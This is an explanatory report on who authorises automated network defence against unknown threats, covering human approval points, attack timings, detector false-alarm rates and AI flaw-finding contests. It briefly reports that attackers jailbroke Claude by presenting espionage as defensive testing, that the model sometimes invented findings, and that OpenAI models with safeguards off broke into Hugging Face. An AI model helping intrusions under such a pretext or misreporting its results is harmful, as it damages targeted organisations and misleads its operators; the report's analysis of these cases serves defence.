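# Who authorises automated network defence against unknown threats, and within what limits

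## How networks are defended automatically, and where permission runs out

Automated network defence uses software to stop attacks on computers and networks without waiting for a person to approve each step. The software monitors machines and the traffic between them, and when something looks like an attack, it blocks a connection, disconnects a machine from the network or suspends a user's account. Each such defensive action, taken without a person's approval, is an automated response. Companies, hospitals, power grids and governments all use automated defence to some degree.

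Most automated network defence is uncontroversial. A mail filter can delete a virus that security companies catalogued years ago without waiting for approval, because people decided long ago that such files should be deleted. Permission is less clear for an unknown threat, which is an attack that matches no signature (the stored fingerprint of an earlier attack), prepared plan or approved category when it arrives. Software may still detect that something is wrong and may be able to stop it, but it also needs authority, which is the right to take an action and has to be given by somebody.

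An unknown attack can become a known one within a day. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of malware that Russia released the night before its troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022. The malware deleted the software that computers need to start up. Within hours, engineers had analysed it, published signatures and named it HermeticWiper. The first victims had no signature to rely on, and the malware was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month later.

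### One alert, from sensor to action

Larger organisations usually give this work to a security operations centre. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a team of analysts who sort alerts, engineers who maintain the tools, managers, and sometimes specialists who study attackers. How such a team handles an alert is easiest to see when the software takes no action by itself. *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes such a case at a customer of Darktrace, the security vendor Heinemeyer works for. The customer had set Darktrace's product to recommend actions and wait for approval.

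The incident began when one device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the company's network had ever contacted. Sensors can detect an event like this in several places. Endpoint detection and response software runs on laptops and servers, records which programs start and what they access, and can stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Other sensors monitor the network, as Darktrace's did here.

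Many centres feed their records of events into a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers them in one place and produces alerts by comparing them with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, gives the example of an organisation that connects only ten of its twelve directory servers, which manage user accounts, and so leaves the platform without records from the other two. Darktrace's software flagged the download because it was rare for that network, not because the software recognised it.

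An analyst then has to investigate. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, lists the steps: check that the incident is real, estimate how severe and urgent it is, sort it by type (such as ransomware or account takeover) and rank it against the others in the queue. An unknown threat is hard to sort by type, and the queue adds to the difficulty. If the detection rules are too sensitive, analysts spend time on false alarms and miss or postpone real ones, a condition that the Australian Signals Directorate calls alert fatigue.

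After triage, someone must approve the response. An analyst may be authorised to disconnect a receptionist's laptop but need a manager's approval to disconnect the payments server. NIST advises organisations to set the criteria for these decisions in advance, including whether a measure should be an emergency workaround removed within hours, a temporary one removed within two weeks, or a permanent fix. A tool carries out the response only after it is approved. Endpoint software isolates the machine, the firewall drops the traffic, or the directory disables the account.

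Darktrace's customer never approved the action the product recommended. The infected device made more than 160,000 failed connection attempts inside the network while looking for ways to spread, went quiet for four days, and then contacted 38 other devices and planted a malicious file on 28 of them. By the end, at least 40 devices were encrypting files. Heinemeyer argues that the product would have stopped the very first download if the customer had let it act, but this is a vendor's claim about something that did not happen. The case is also weaker evidence for the need for a fast response than it looks, because the attack ran for about five days and a person could have stopped it on any of them by acting on the recommendation.

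### From a log entry to a shutdown

The actions open to a defender run from the nearly harmless to the drastic:

1. Log the event and leave it alone.
2. Rate-limit the source, so that it can make only so many requests a minute. This slows someone who is guessing passwords and still lets a real customer in.
3. Block an address, so that nothing passes between it and the network.
4. Isolate a machine from the rest of the network. Whoever was using it stops work.
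5. Revoke credentials, which locks a person, or a program that runs under that account, out of every system the account could reach.
6. Shut down a service for everyone, attackers and customers alike.

As the attack went on, Darktrace recommended steps further up this ladder, first blocking connections to one address, then blocking everything the infected device sent out, and finally full quarantine. Microsoft Defender has finer steps. It can restrict a suspect account on the machines it protects without disabling the account, and its automatic isolation of a device expires after a set time and leaves open the connections that investigators need.

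The order is only rough, because how serious an action is depends so much on its target. Blocking an address, for example, is more serious if the address belongs to the company that processes the firm's card payments. On some systems, the most drastic action is never safe. Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, gives the example of the software that runs a nuclear power plant, which nobody should shut down abruptly. A false block, meaning a defensive action against legitimate traffic, users or machines, can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, and whoever authorises an action accepts that range of possible harm.

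### Three ways of giving permission

Suppose ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for their return, reaches a laptop in an accounts department. It may belong to a family that security companies have catalogued, or it may be new. Organisations today have three ways of permitting a response, and whether the ransomware is already known matters for all three.

The most cautious arrangement is for software to advise and a person to act. If the ransomware is a catalogued family, the alert includes its name, the analyst knows what it will do next, and isolating the laptop takes a click. If it is new, the alert shows only that a laptop in accounts is behaving strangely, and the analyst has to find out why before asking anyone to cut it off. Either way, the laptop stays connected until someone acts. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation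 capabilities* describes the extreme case, in which a customer's settings require approval and a proposed action lapses if nobody responds within seven days, with the same effect as a rejection.

A playbook is a written sequence of responses that people approved in advance for a recognised kind of attack. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs it when the trigger appears. As part of that approval, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that security staff choose which steps to automate, that developers work out what the automation might do to in-house software, and that lawyers or compliance experts look at the regulatory consequences. With the catalogued ransomware, the endpoint software reports a match, and the platform isolates the laptop and suspends the account before an analyst has read the alert. NIST suggests that organisations consider extending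 such permission to outsiders, for instance by letting an internet provider act automatically against a flood of hostile traffic. With the new ransomware, the trigger may never appear. The platform then either does nothing or passes the unusual activity to an analyst, who must decide how to respond.

Whether an attack "fits a category" depends partly on how people defined the categories, because an attack that starts in a new way can end in familiar behaviour. Ransomware that nobody has seen before still has to encrypt files, so a playbook can use rapid encryption across many shared folders as its trigger, whatever the program is called. This catches the attack late, after some files are already lost.

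The remaining way is to trust the vendor. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications, works out which of these an attacker controls, and contains them during the attack. Microsoft builds the detectors, and the customer does not have to write a playbook. Microsoft states a confidence of 99 per cent or higher for containment, by which it means precision (at least 99 of every 100 detections are correct). Such a system can handle catalogued ransomware with little difficulty, and may well act against new ransomware too, because it weighs the whole pattern of an incident and does not depend on one known indicator.

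That is an advantage over a playbook, but the weakness of this route is its evidence. The 99 per cent precision comes from Microsoft's production data, and a company with unusual in-house software might see a worse figure. Precision also leaves out the attacks that the detectors miss. In guidance on AI for cyber defence published in May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to test such tools in their own environment before relying on them, because a vendor's claims and demonstrations are not enough to show how a tool will perform there.

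The buyer may also have permitted more than it realises. Microsoft explains in its setup instructions that attack disruption goes ahead without manual approval even at Defender's "semi" automation level, where some or all routine clean-up of files waits for approval. An administrator who picks that level could reasonably, but wrongly, think that people approve every important action. To exclude a group of devices from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages for all but a few devices.

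### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in automated defence as in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop when the software needs their approval before each action, which is also called per-action approval. A person is on the loop when the software acts by itself while they watch and can stop or reverse the action. A person is out of the loop when the software acts and nobody is in a position to intervene, though someone may read the log later.

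When a tool only gives advice, a person stays in the loop by definition. Playbooks and vendor systems leave more choice about how much a person is involved. Darktrace lets customers limit its autonomous mode to certain hours, devices or events, and reports that many customers confirm every action at first and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Lohn and colleagues observe that a defensive system loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step, but they still require that operators be able to redirect it or turn it off.

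How useful it is to be able to intervene depends on the action. In inline blocking, a device on the path that traffic must travel compares each packet with its rules and drops any that match. An engineer watching the dashboard can't save a packet, because it is dropped before the screen refreshes, but can remove the rule afterwards. The term "on the loop" fits this role well only when that later correction still helps the people whose traffic was dropped.

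### The question Morley asked

In *On Earned Autonomy* (January 2026), Simon Morley considers a machine that acts within microseconds to defend a network against a threat that no person has yet classified, and asks, "who authorised it? Under what constraints? With what accountability?" He distinguishes advice, playbooks and vendor claims, and argues that all three work for known threats but none settles how to authorise action against unknown ones. He says that regulation, insurance and liability law assume that a person made a decision. He finds that legitimacy is missing. Authority is legitimate when someone entitled to give it does so for good reasons and answers to the people it affects.

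Morley stands to gain if readers believe that the gap is wide, because he founded NullRabbit Labs, which builds one program to judge traffic and another to block it. He proposes that software should gain authority through a tested record of good decisions. Lohn and colleagues had already raised the question in 2023, when they asked for thresholds that match a system's authority to the risk of its decisions and noted that companies, not policymakers, were choosing how much autonomy to allow.

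The Australian Signals Directorate answers this question in its May guidance, so he overstates the case when he describes the current answer as silence. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the guidance as joint work with the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies. Under the guidance, software should act alone only where the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. People should approve high-impact actions, and in uncertain cases the software should propose a response for a human responder to review. The preapproval covers an action, so it need not name the attack. For example, a firm could agree in advance to isolate for one hour any office laptop that departs sharply from its normal behaviour, and that permission would cover ransomware nobody has catalogued.

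It would not cover the payments server, or an attack that only a shutdown could stop. In those cases, the agencies want a person to decide. They have kept this position as attacks have become more capable. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models, with their usual safeguards off, found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. In response, it urged organisations that deploy AI agents to set clear approval points for higher-risk actions and to widen autonomy only as confidence in the systems grows. A responder at an approval point can protect the network only by deciding before the attack has finished.

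## When a human decision comes too late

Whether a person's approval comes in time to protect the network depends on an inequality:

**detection time + decision time + action time < time to serious harm**

Detection time runs from the attacker's entry to the alert. Decision time runs from the alert to someone's approval, including the time spent investigating what the alert means. Action time is how long a block or isolation takes to take effect. Serious harm is whatever the organisation most needs to avoid, such as encrypted servers or a stolen customer database, and the time to serious harm is also measured from entry.

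An attack runs at machine speed when it does its harm before a qualified person could understand it and decide how to respond. Automated response removes the decision time but doesn't change the time needed to detect the attack or carry out the response, so it protects the network only if detection and action together take less time than the attack needs to do harm. If the alert comes after the data has gone, even a response within a millisecond is too late to prevent the loss.

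### Ransomware in half an hour, espionage over months

Criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they controlled to a second, according to the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026). This example treats that spread as the serious harm, because after it isolating one laptop no longer ends the incident. If a ransomware gang spreads at the average speed, the alert comes after one minute and isolation takes another minute, a person has 27 minutes to decide. An analyst at a desk who decides in ten minutes would have the laptop isolated at minute 12, in time. If the analyst has to wake a manager, who takes 40 minutes to log in and agree, the laptop is isolated at minute 42, too late. Software acting alone would isolate it at minute two, but even that would be too late for the fastest intrusion CrowdStrike recorded, which spread in 27 seconds.

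For espionage, by contrast, *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the median time before anyone detects an intrusion at 122 days (Kutscher, 2026). If the spies copied the first valuable mailbox in week one, the inequality failed that week. However quickly the team decides on day 122, it can protect only the mail the spies have not yet taken. Spending a day deciding what to do lengthens the intrusion by less than one per cent, and the team may well need that day, since intruders who have had four months probably have more than one way back in. Darktrace's customer, with about five days to act on a recommendation, was closer to this case than to the first.

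### The newest timings

Most published timings come from companies that sell faster detection and response. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cautions that each set of statistics reflects the caseload of the firm behind it. *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that Unit 42, the response team of Palo Alto Networks, handled in 2025, all serious enough for the victim to call for help. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from the year to October 2025, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Kutscher draws on 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations.

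| Interval | Time | Vendor's figures |
|---|---|---|
| First machine to second machine | average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to first attempt on the directory servers | median 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Entry to data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter, median two days | Unit 42 |
| Entry to data theft | about 79 hours | Sophos |
| Entry to detection | median three days | Sophos |
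| Entry to detection | median 14 days, 122 for espionage | Kutscher |

The fastest attacks have sped up more than the typical one. The headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in Unit 42 (2026) refers to the fastest quarter of intrusions, which had needed 285 minutes to reach data theft a year earlier. But the share of intrusions that reached data theft within an hour rose only from 19 to 22 per cent.

Sophos also found that thieves took the data 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack. In a case like that, the data has been copied before anyone can be asked to approve a response, so automating approval would not protect it.

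Kutscher also reports that the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off of the access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group has not necessarily stolen or encrypted anything by then, but an alert that used to look minor may now be the last warning before ransomware.

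Sophos found that attackers launched 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours. Their preference for nights and weekends is weaker than it sounds, because about 70 per cent of the week falls outside a ten-hour working day from Monday to Friday. Still, the time a decision takes outside working hours is usually what matters most. A company can shorten it by paying for a night shift or by automating.

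Vendors also measure the time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its exploitation, and their figures seem to contradict each other. Kutscher estimates the mean at minus seven days, so attackers on average start before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figure for 2018 as 63 days. CrowdStrike (2026) found that, for flaws with published working attack code, 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of publication. Sophos, however, reports a median of 322 days between a patch or advisory and the attack.

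The figures probably differ because Sophos timed attacks on its own customers, in the 52 cases where it could identify the flaw, while Google averaged how soon attackers first used a flaw. Some attackers start early, but many victims are attacked much later through a flaw they could have fixed. Two-thirds of the 52 cases involved the same SonicWall bug, so the 322-day figure may not apply to other flaws.

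An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the shrinking gap as proof that human review now makes defenders too slow to stop attackers in some settings. The argument is fair for patching, but it does not establish how quickly someone must decide to isolate a machine, because an attacker who enters through an undisclosed flaw may still take months to do harm.

There are far fewer figures for defenders. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* describes an old industry target of one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and sixty to remediate. A team that met the target would need 71 minutes, which is far too long for the 29-minute gang and one minute less than Unit 42's 72. Real teams may be slower. Unit 42's investigators had to combine evidence from two or more separate sources in 87 per cent of cases, and an analyst facing a live attack has to do much the same before deciding.

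### Attackers who use AI

The best-known evidence that AI is shortening the time available for human decisions is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The attackers had tricked the model by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

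The attackers still had people review Claude's work. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In the company's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operators had reason to check, because Claude sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that did not work. Even at several operations per second, the theft took hours, so a defender who spotted the intrusion early and decided as quickly as the attackers did would have been in time to stop it.

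Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That is enough time for an analyst on shift to decide on a response, but probably not for an organisation that has to hold a meeting first.

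Governments expect attacks to get faster. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) offers no attack timings to support this. Most of its advice is familiar, such as exposing fewer systems, patching faster, limiting access, and rehearsing incidents to contain them quickly. The agencies also want defenders to use AI to respond faster, but they do not ask anyone to remove human approval.

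### The governance latency gap

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) uses the term "governance latency gap" for situations in which a system can operate safely only by acting faster than the human judgement, authorisation or accountability processes that existing rules assume.

Their example is an electricity substation. Defence software monitoring the control network detects commands aimed at the protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, and classifies the commands as malicious with high confidence. To stop failures from cascading through the grid, the software may have to isolate the substation within milliseconds. An operator following the usual procedure needs minutes or hours, and the decision alone takes thousands of times too long.

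The authors describe their scenario as stylised, and they cite no real attack that left a defender only milliseconds to respond. They add that in current practice such software could usually take only network measures, and could not change relay settings or switch equipment without a person's authorisation. The example therefore shows how a gap could arise, but not how often this happens.

The concept also combines delays in authorisation and accountability, but only the delay in authorisation belongs in the inequality, because authorisation must come before the action to be useful. Accountability can be assigned weeks later without letting the attacker through, although according to the paper it will probably be harder to assign when no person made the decision.

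An article for West Point's Modern War Institute goes further, arguing that if an autonomous system finishes an action before a person can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. That follows only if nobody gave permission in advance. Yazdinejad and colleagues want people to give that permission by setting the system's limits when they design it.

### Hutchins's objection

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks talk of machine speed is mostly marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he rejects vendors' claims that AI has brought attacks up to machine speed and that only AI can stop them.

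Hutchins points out that self-copying programs called worms spread quickly without generative AI, which is slow by comparison. The Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988, infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry spread to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers. The time attackers take to spread was also falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Hutchins sees little evidence that AI explains the later decline. Two of the vendors partly agree with him. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and Sophos's responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video.

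He then argues that AI products for security operations centres often speed up the wrong step. After an alert, many organisations review the incident and consult other departments, which can take days, before anyone removes the attacker. If remediation takes 30 minutes and the attacker spreads in 29, the attacker will spread first even if an AI sorts the alerts in milliseconds.

Hutchins would rather take away what the attacker needs. Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps passwords and other secrets in a separate virtual enclave, so that an intruder who controls the machine cannot copy them. LAPS, another Windows tool, gives each machine its own local administrator password. Companies often use the same one on every machine, which lets a thief who steals it from one log in to the rest. Segmentation stops office computers from connecting to each other when they have no reason to. These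 measures lengthen the time to serious harm in the inequality, perhaps indefinitely, so the decision time matters much less.

He accepts automated response. Alerts about credential theft are rarely false, he says, and should trigger immediate quarantine and an account lockout, which nearly every endpoint product can do without AI. He favours acting immediately because a company can reconnect a machine but "can't un-ransom a network". The history he recounts also supports the view that people are sometimes too slow, since nobody could have approved a response to Slammer in the time it took to double. He disputes that this problem is new and that AI is the remedy.

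The weakest part of his case is the claim that attackers are not adopting AI on any scale. It rests largely on his own experience of criminals' infrastructure. The blog post flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* endorses his defences but objects that nobody can check that experience. It also objects that he accepts CrowdStrike's 29 minutes while doubting the 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-using groups from the same press release. (It is just as hard on Anthropic's 2025 account, which nobody outside the company has corroborated.)

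Hutchins also cites a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated, undefended company network in only three of ten attempts. OpenAI's models have since broken into a real company, Hugging Face. His advice still holds, because a password that the attacker cannot reach is equally safe whether the attacker is a person, a script or a language model.

### Flaws that nobody knows about

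Defenders cannot patch a flaw they have not heard of, but Hutchins argues that they can still detect or obstruct what an attacker does after exploiting one, because the attacker has to act inside a network the defender controls. This argument works well for an ordinary office network, where an attacker who uses an unknown flaw to get into a laptop still needs passwords and a route to other machines. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps helped the attacker in more than 90 per cent of breaches, though closing those gaps would not necessarily have stopped every breach.

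The answer is much weaker when the attacker needs no second step. Kutscher describes espionage groups that exploit undisclosed flaws in routers and remote-access gateways and read passwords and data as they pass through. These devices typically lack endpoint monitoring, and the attackers don't move to a workstation, so defenders have no such move to detect. However, these intrusions can last more than a year, so the defender's problem is detecting them, and a person would have plenty of time to decide.

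A worm that exploits an unknown flaw in a service that has to stay reachable can do its damage on arrival. Segmentation may limit how far it spreads, but the exposed machines are compromised unless something blocks it within seconds. Some thefts are nearly as quick even without an unknown flaw. CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

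A human is too slow to stop fast worms and thefts that take only a few minutes, and would be too slow to protect the substation if an attack really left only milliseconds. Whether a human can stop ransomware that takes half an hour depends on the organisation. An analyst on shift who is allowed to isolate a machine can act in time, but one who has to wake a manager first probably can't. A human does have time to respond to espionage and to the median intrusion in Unit 42's cases, where two days passed between entry and data theft.

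In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks suggests that companies could fully automate their response to known threats and leave people to look at the completely new ones. That is sensible when a new attack is slow, but the person responsible cannot decide in time when it is fast.

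## What makes a threat unknown, and how often software misjudges it

Fink suggests leaving known threats to software and new ones to people, which only works if someone can tell them apart. This is difficult because people in security use "unknown" for at least four different things, some of which a playbook can handle.

### Four things called unknown

The mildest kind of unknown threat is old malware with an unlisted signature. If criminals change a few bytes of the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one, and a scanner that compares fingerprints misses it. Once it runs, the malware behaves as earlier versions did, so a playbook triggered by behaviour such as rapid encryption covers it.

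An undisclosed flaw, or zero-day, is a weakness that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Log4Shell was a zero-day in Log4j, a component that thousands of programs use to keep logs. An attacker who got the right line of text into a log could make the server fetch and run any code they chose. The flaw was more than eight years old when it became public in 2021. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) points out that although the way in was new, attackers have long sought to run their own code on other people's servers. The paper collects 937 records of zero-days from the past 20 years and concludes that most of these attacks go on to follow familiar patterns. A playbook can therefore often cover what the attacker does after the break-in, even though it can't cover the break-in itself.

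The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Only 42 of the 937 records identify what was new about the attack, and most of the others come from two databases that list only flaws exploited before disclosure. The conclusion still fits Hutchins's argument that an intruder has to act inside a network the defender controls, and it has the same exception, an attack that succeeds in a single step.

New behaviour is a method of attack that nobody has described before. For example, an intruder might smuggle stolen files out inside the company's own nightly backups. The intruder may need only a stolen password, not an undisclosed flaw. No playbook has a trigger for this unless the attack ends in something recognisable, by which time the files have gone.

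The last case is a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar setting, and it may not be an attack. An IT department spends a weekend moving its shared folders to encrypted storage. The security software detects one account rapidly opening, rewriting and encrypting thousands of files, as ransomware does. A playbook written for this pattern suspends the account halfway through the migration. A manager approved the work, but the approval is recorded in a calendar and does not show in the traffic. If someone tells the security team, the firm can switch the rule off for that account until Monday, but real ransomware running under the same account would go unstopped during that time.

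### How software learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the usual way to look for behaviour that no signature or playbook describes. The software builds a statistical picture of ordinary activity and measures how far each new event departs from it. One of the detectors that Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. It works like this:

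1. The software reduces each flow, meaning one exchange between two machines, to 82 numbers, such as how long it lasted and how large its packets were.
2. It trains the network on 80,000 harmless flows. The network must squeeze each one down to 16 numbers and then rebuild the original from those 16. It becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of flow it has often seen.
3. A new flow goes through the same process. The worse the rebuilt copy matches the original, the higher the flow's score.
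4. To set the threshold, Zaro scored harmless flows from a separate set of 20,000 and chose the score that 99 per cent of them stayed below.
5. Any flow above the threshold raises an alarm.

The training data contains no attacks. The score measures how much a flow differs from past traffic, and the threshold is set so that about one harmless flow in a hundred raises an alarm, even when there is no attack. Harmless traffic is often unusual, for example when someone installs a new printer or an accountant works from abroad for a week. Attacks can also look ordinary, since someone who logs in with a stolen password at ten in the morning looks much like the employee.

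In Zaro's results, the autoencoder scored a random attack flow as more unusual than a random harmless one about 90 per cent of the time. At the 1 per cent threshold, however, it caught only 4.6 per cent of attacks, averaged over six types, and almost none of the password guessing. It missed the rest because they scored below the most unusual 1 per cent of harmless flows.

### Ten million connections a day

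A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose a company's network carries 10 million connections a day, and 100 of them are hostile. The software catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.02 per cent of the harmless ones. (The 0.02 per cent comes from an example of Morley's, not from a measurement.) It makes 99 correct blocks a day and about 2,000 false ones, since 0.02 per cent of nearly 10 million is 2,000. The share of blocks that are right is:

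**correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + false blocks) = 99 ÷ 2,099 = 4.7%**

A buyer who hears "99 per cent detection and 0.02 per cent false alarms" would probably expect nearly every block to be right. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare attacks are to begin with. Changing one or two of the numbers at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share that are right |
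|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2,000 | 4.7% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.002% | 99 | 200 | 33% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.00001% | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Hostile connections rise to 100,000 | 99,000 | 1,980 | 98% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 1%, detection falls to 76% | 76 | 100,000 | 0.08% |

Catching more attacks hardly helps, because the false blocks come from harmless traffic. The software in this example could make only one mistake in ten million if it were to reach the 99 per cent precision that Microsoft states for its own product. The number of attacks matters just as much. During a flood of 100,000 hostile connections, 98 per cent of the blocks made by the same software with the same settings are correct, which is one reason why automatic blocking suits floods.

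A defender can also wait for a second sign of attack before blocking. If two detectors each had a 0.02 per cent false-alarm rate and made their mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag the same harmless connection less than once a day, and both would still flag the same 98 of the 100 hostile ones. Microsoft's product probably reaches its figure partly by combining signals that agree.

Mistakes are seldom independent, though. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the problem for software that one AI model writes and another checks, and the same formula works for false alarms:

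**chance that both are wrong = (chance the first is wrong × chance the second is wrong) + covariance**

The covariance measures how much the two detectors tend to fail on the same cases, and it is usually positive because some cases are hard for any detector. For example, a network monitor and endpoint software would both register a weekend data migration as unusual. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 false blocks a day would remain, and only about 9 per cent of blocks would be correct.

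The sum also leaves out who suffers. Two thousand false blocks might mean 2,000 customers turned away, or one backup server refused 2,000 times.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The 99 per cent detection rate in the example is generous for an attack that is new to the software. Zaro's main experiment measured detection of such attacks using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public recording of five days of traffic on a test network with each attack labelled. The attacks fall into six families: floods from one source, floods from many sources, port scans (which look for services a machine exposes), password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites.

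Zaro first trained four models on all six families, then retrained them with each family left out in turn and tested them on the missing one. Zaro repeated each test five times on different random samples, always setting the threshold for 1 per cent false alarms. Two other detectors, including the autoencoder, learned only from harmless traffic, so every attack was new to them.

| Detector | Attacks caught, family in training | Attacks caught, family left out |
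|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 100% | 76% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 100% | 40% |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 99.9% | 26% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9% | 23% |
| Isolation forest (harmless traffic only) | – | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder (harmless traffic only) | – | 4.6% |

Even these averages overstate how well the models detect unfamiliar attacks. All four models caught every flood from many sources when that family was left out of the training data, probably because the data still included similar floods from a single source. The random forest caught more than 80 per cent of unfamiliar port scans in two of its five runs and about a quarter in the other three, although only the random sampling and starting point had changed. A company could test a detector, retrain it on a fresh sample of the same traffic, and end up with one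 that misses attacks that the first one caught.

The models did much better on altered copies of known attacks. When Zaro changed features that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing, at most roughly doubling a typical feature, every model still caught at least 90.9 per cent. So the software can handle a threat that is new in little more than its signature, but it does badly with new behaviour. A vendor that tests its product on disguised versions of old attacks therefore learns little about how it will handle new ones.

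These were fairly simple models that used only network traffic, and a commercial product that also monitors programs and accounts may do better. On a second public recording, the random forest caught 83 per cent of unfamiliar attacks and XGBoost caught 71 per cent. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that what follows a break-in through an undisclosed flaw is usually familiar. If so, such attacks may also be easier to catch than this test implies. But a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking, because it would produce 100,000 false blocks a day in the example. Any stricter threshold would catch the same number of attacks or fewer.

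*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports a much better figure, 99.07 per cent accuracy on novel attacks. But its test labelled traffic as zero-day when it lay beyond a chosen distance from the known examples, so the high score may partly reflect how well the system's output matches its own rule. The system also wrongly flagged 2.21 per cent of harmless samples. On the network in the example, that rate would produce about 221,000 false blocks a day, and fewer than one block in 2,000 would be correct even if the system caught every attack.

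### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also reduce the number of unknown threats by finding undisclosed flaws before attackers do. The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested whether software could do this without people. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs where the organisers had planted flaws. Each system had up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Systems earned points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

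DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task. The 43 patched flaws are 68 per cent of those planted and 80 per cent of those found. (DARPA's announcement also gives 68 per cent as the share of found flaws, an error Ghanem repeats.) The systems also found real flaws, of which DARPA counted 18 at the time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

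These results are impressive for software working alone, but they combine seven systems, and a company running only one would find less. The software was also less reliable at patching flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI patching tools on the same planted flaws, and experts found that between 38 and 46 per cent of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but produced the wrong colours at the edges. The two top-placed finalists did better, with 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong.

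Progress since then has been quick. The contest systems were hard to reuse at first because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, adapted the winner to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single autonomous run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, which Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts at roughly $1,280 per flaw. An attacker with a comparable model could run the same search, so for a while there may be more zero-day attacks as well as more fixes.

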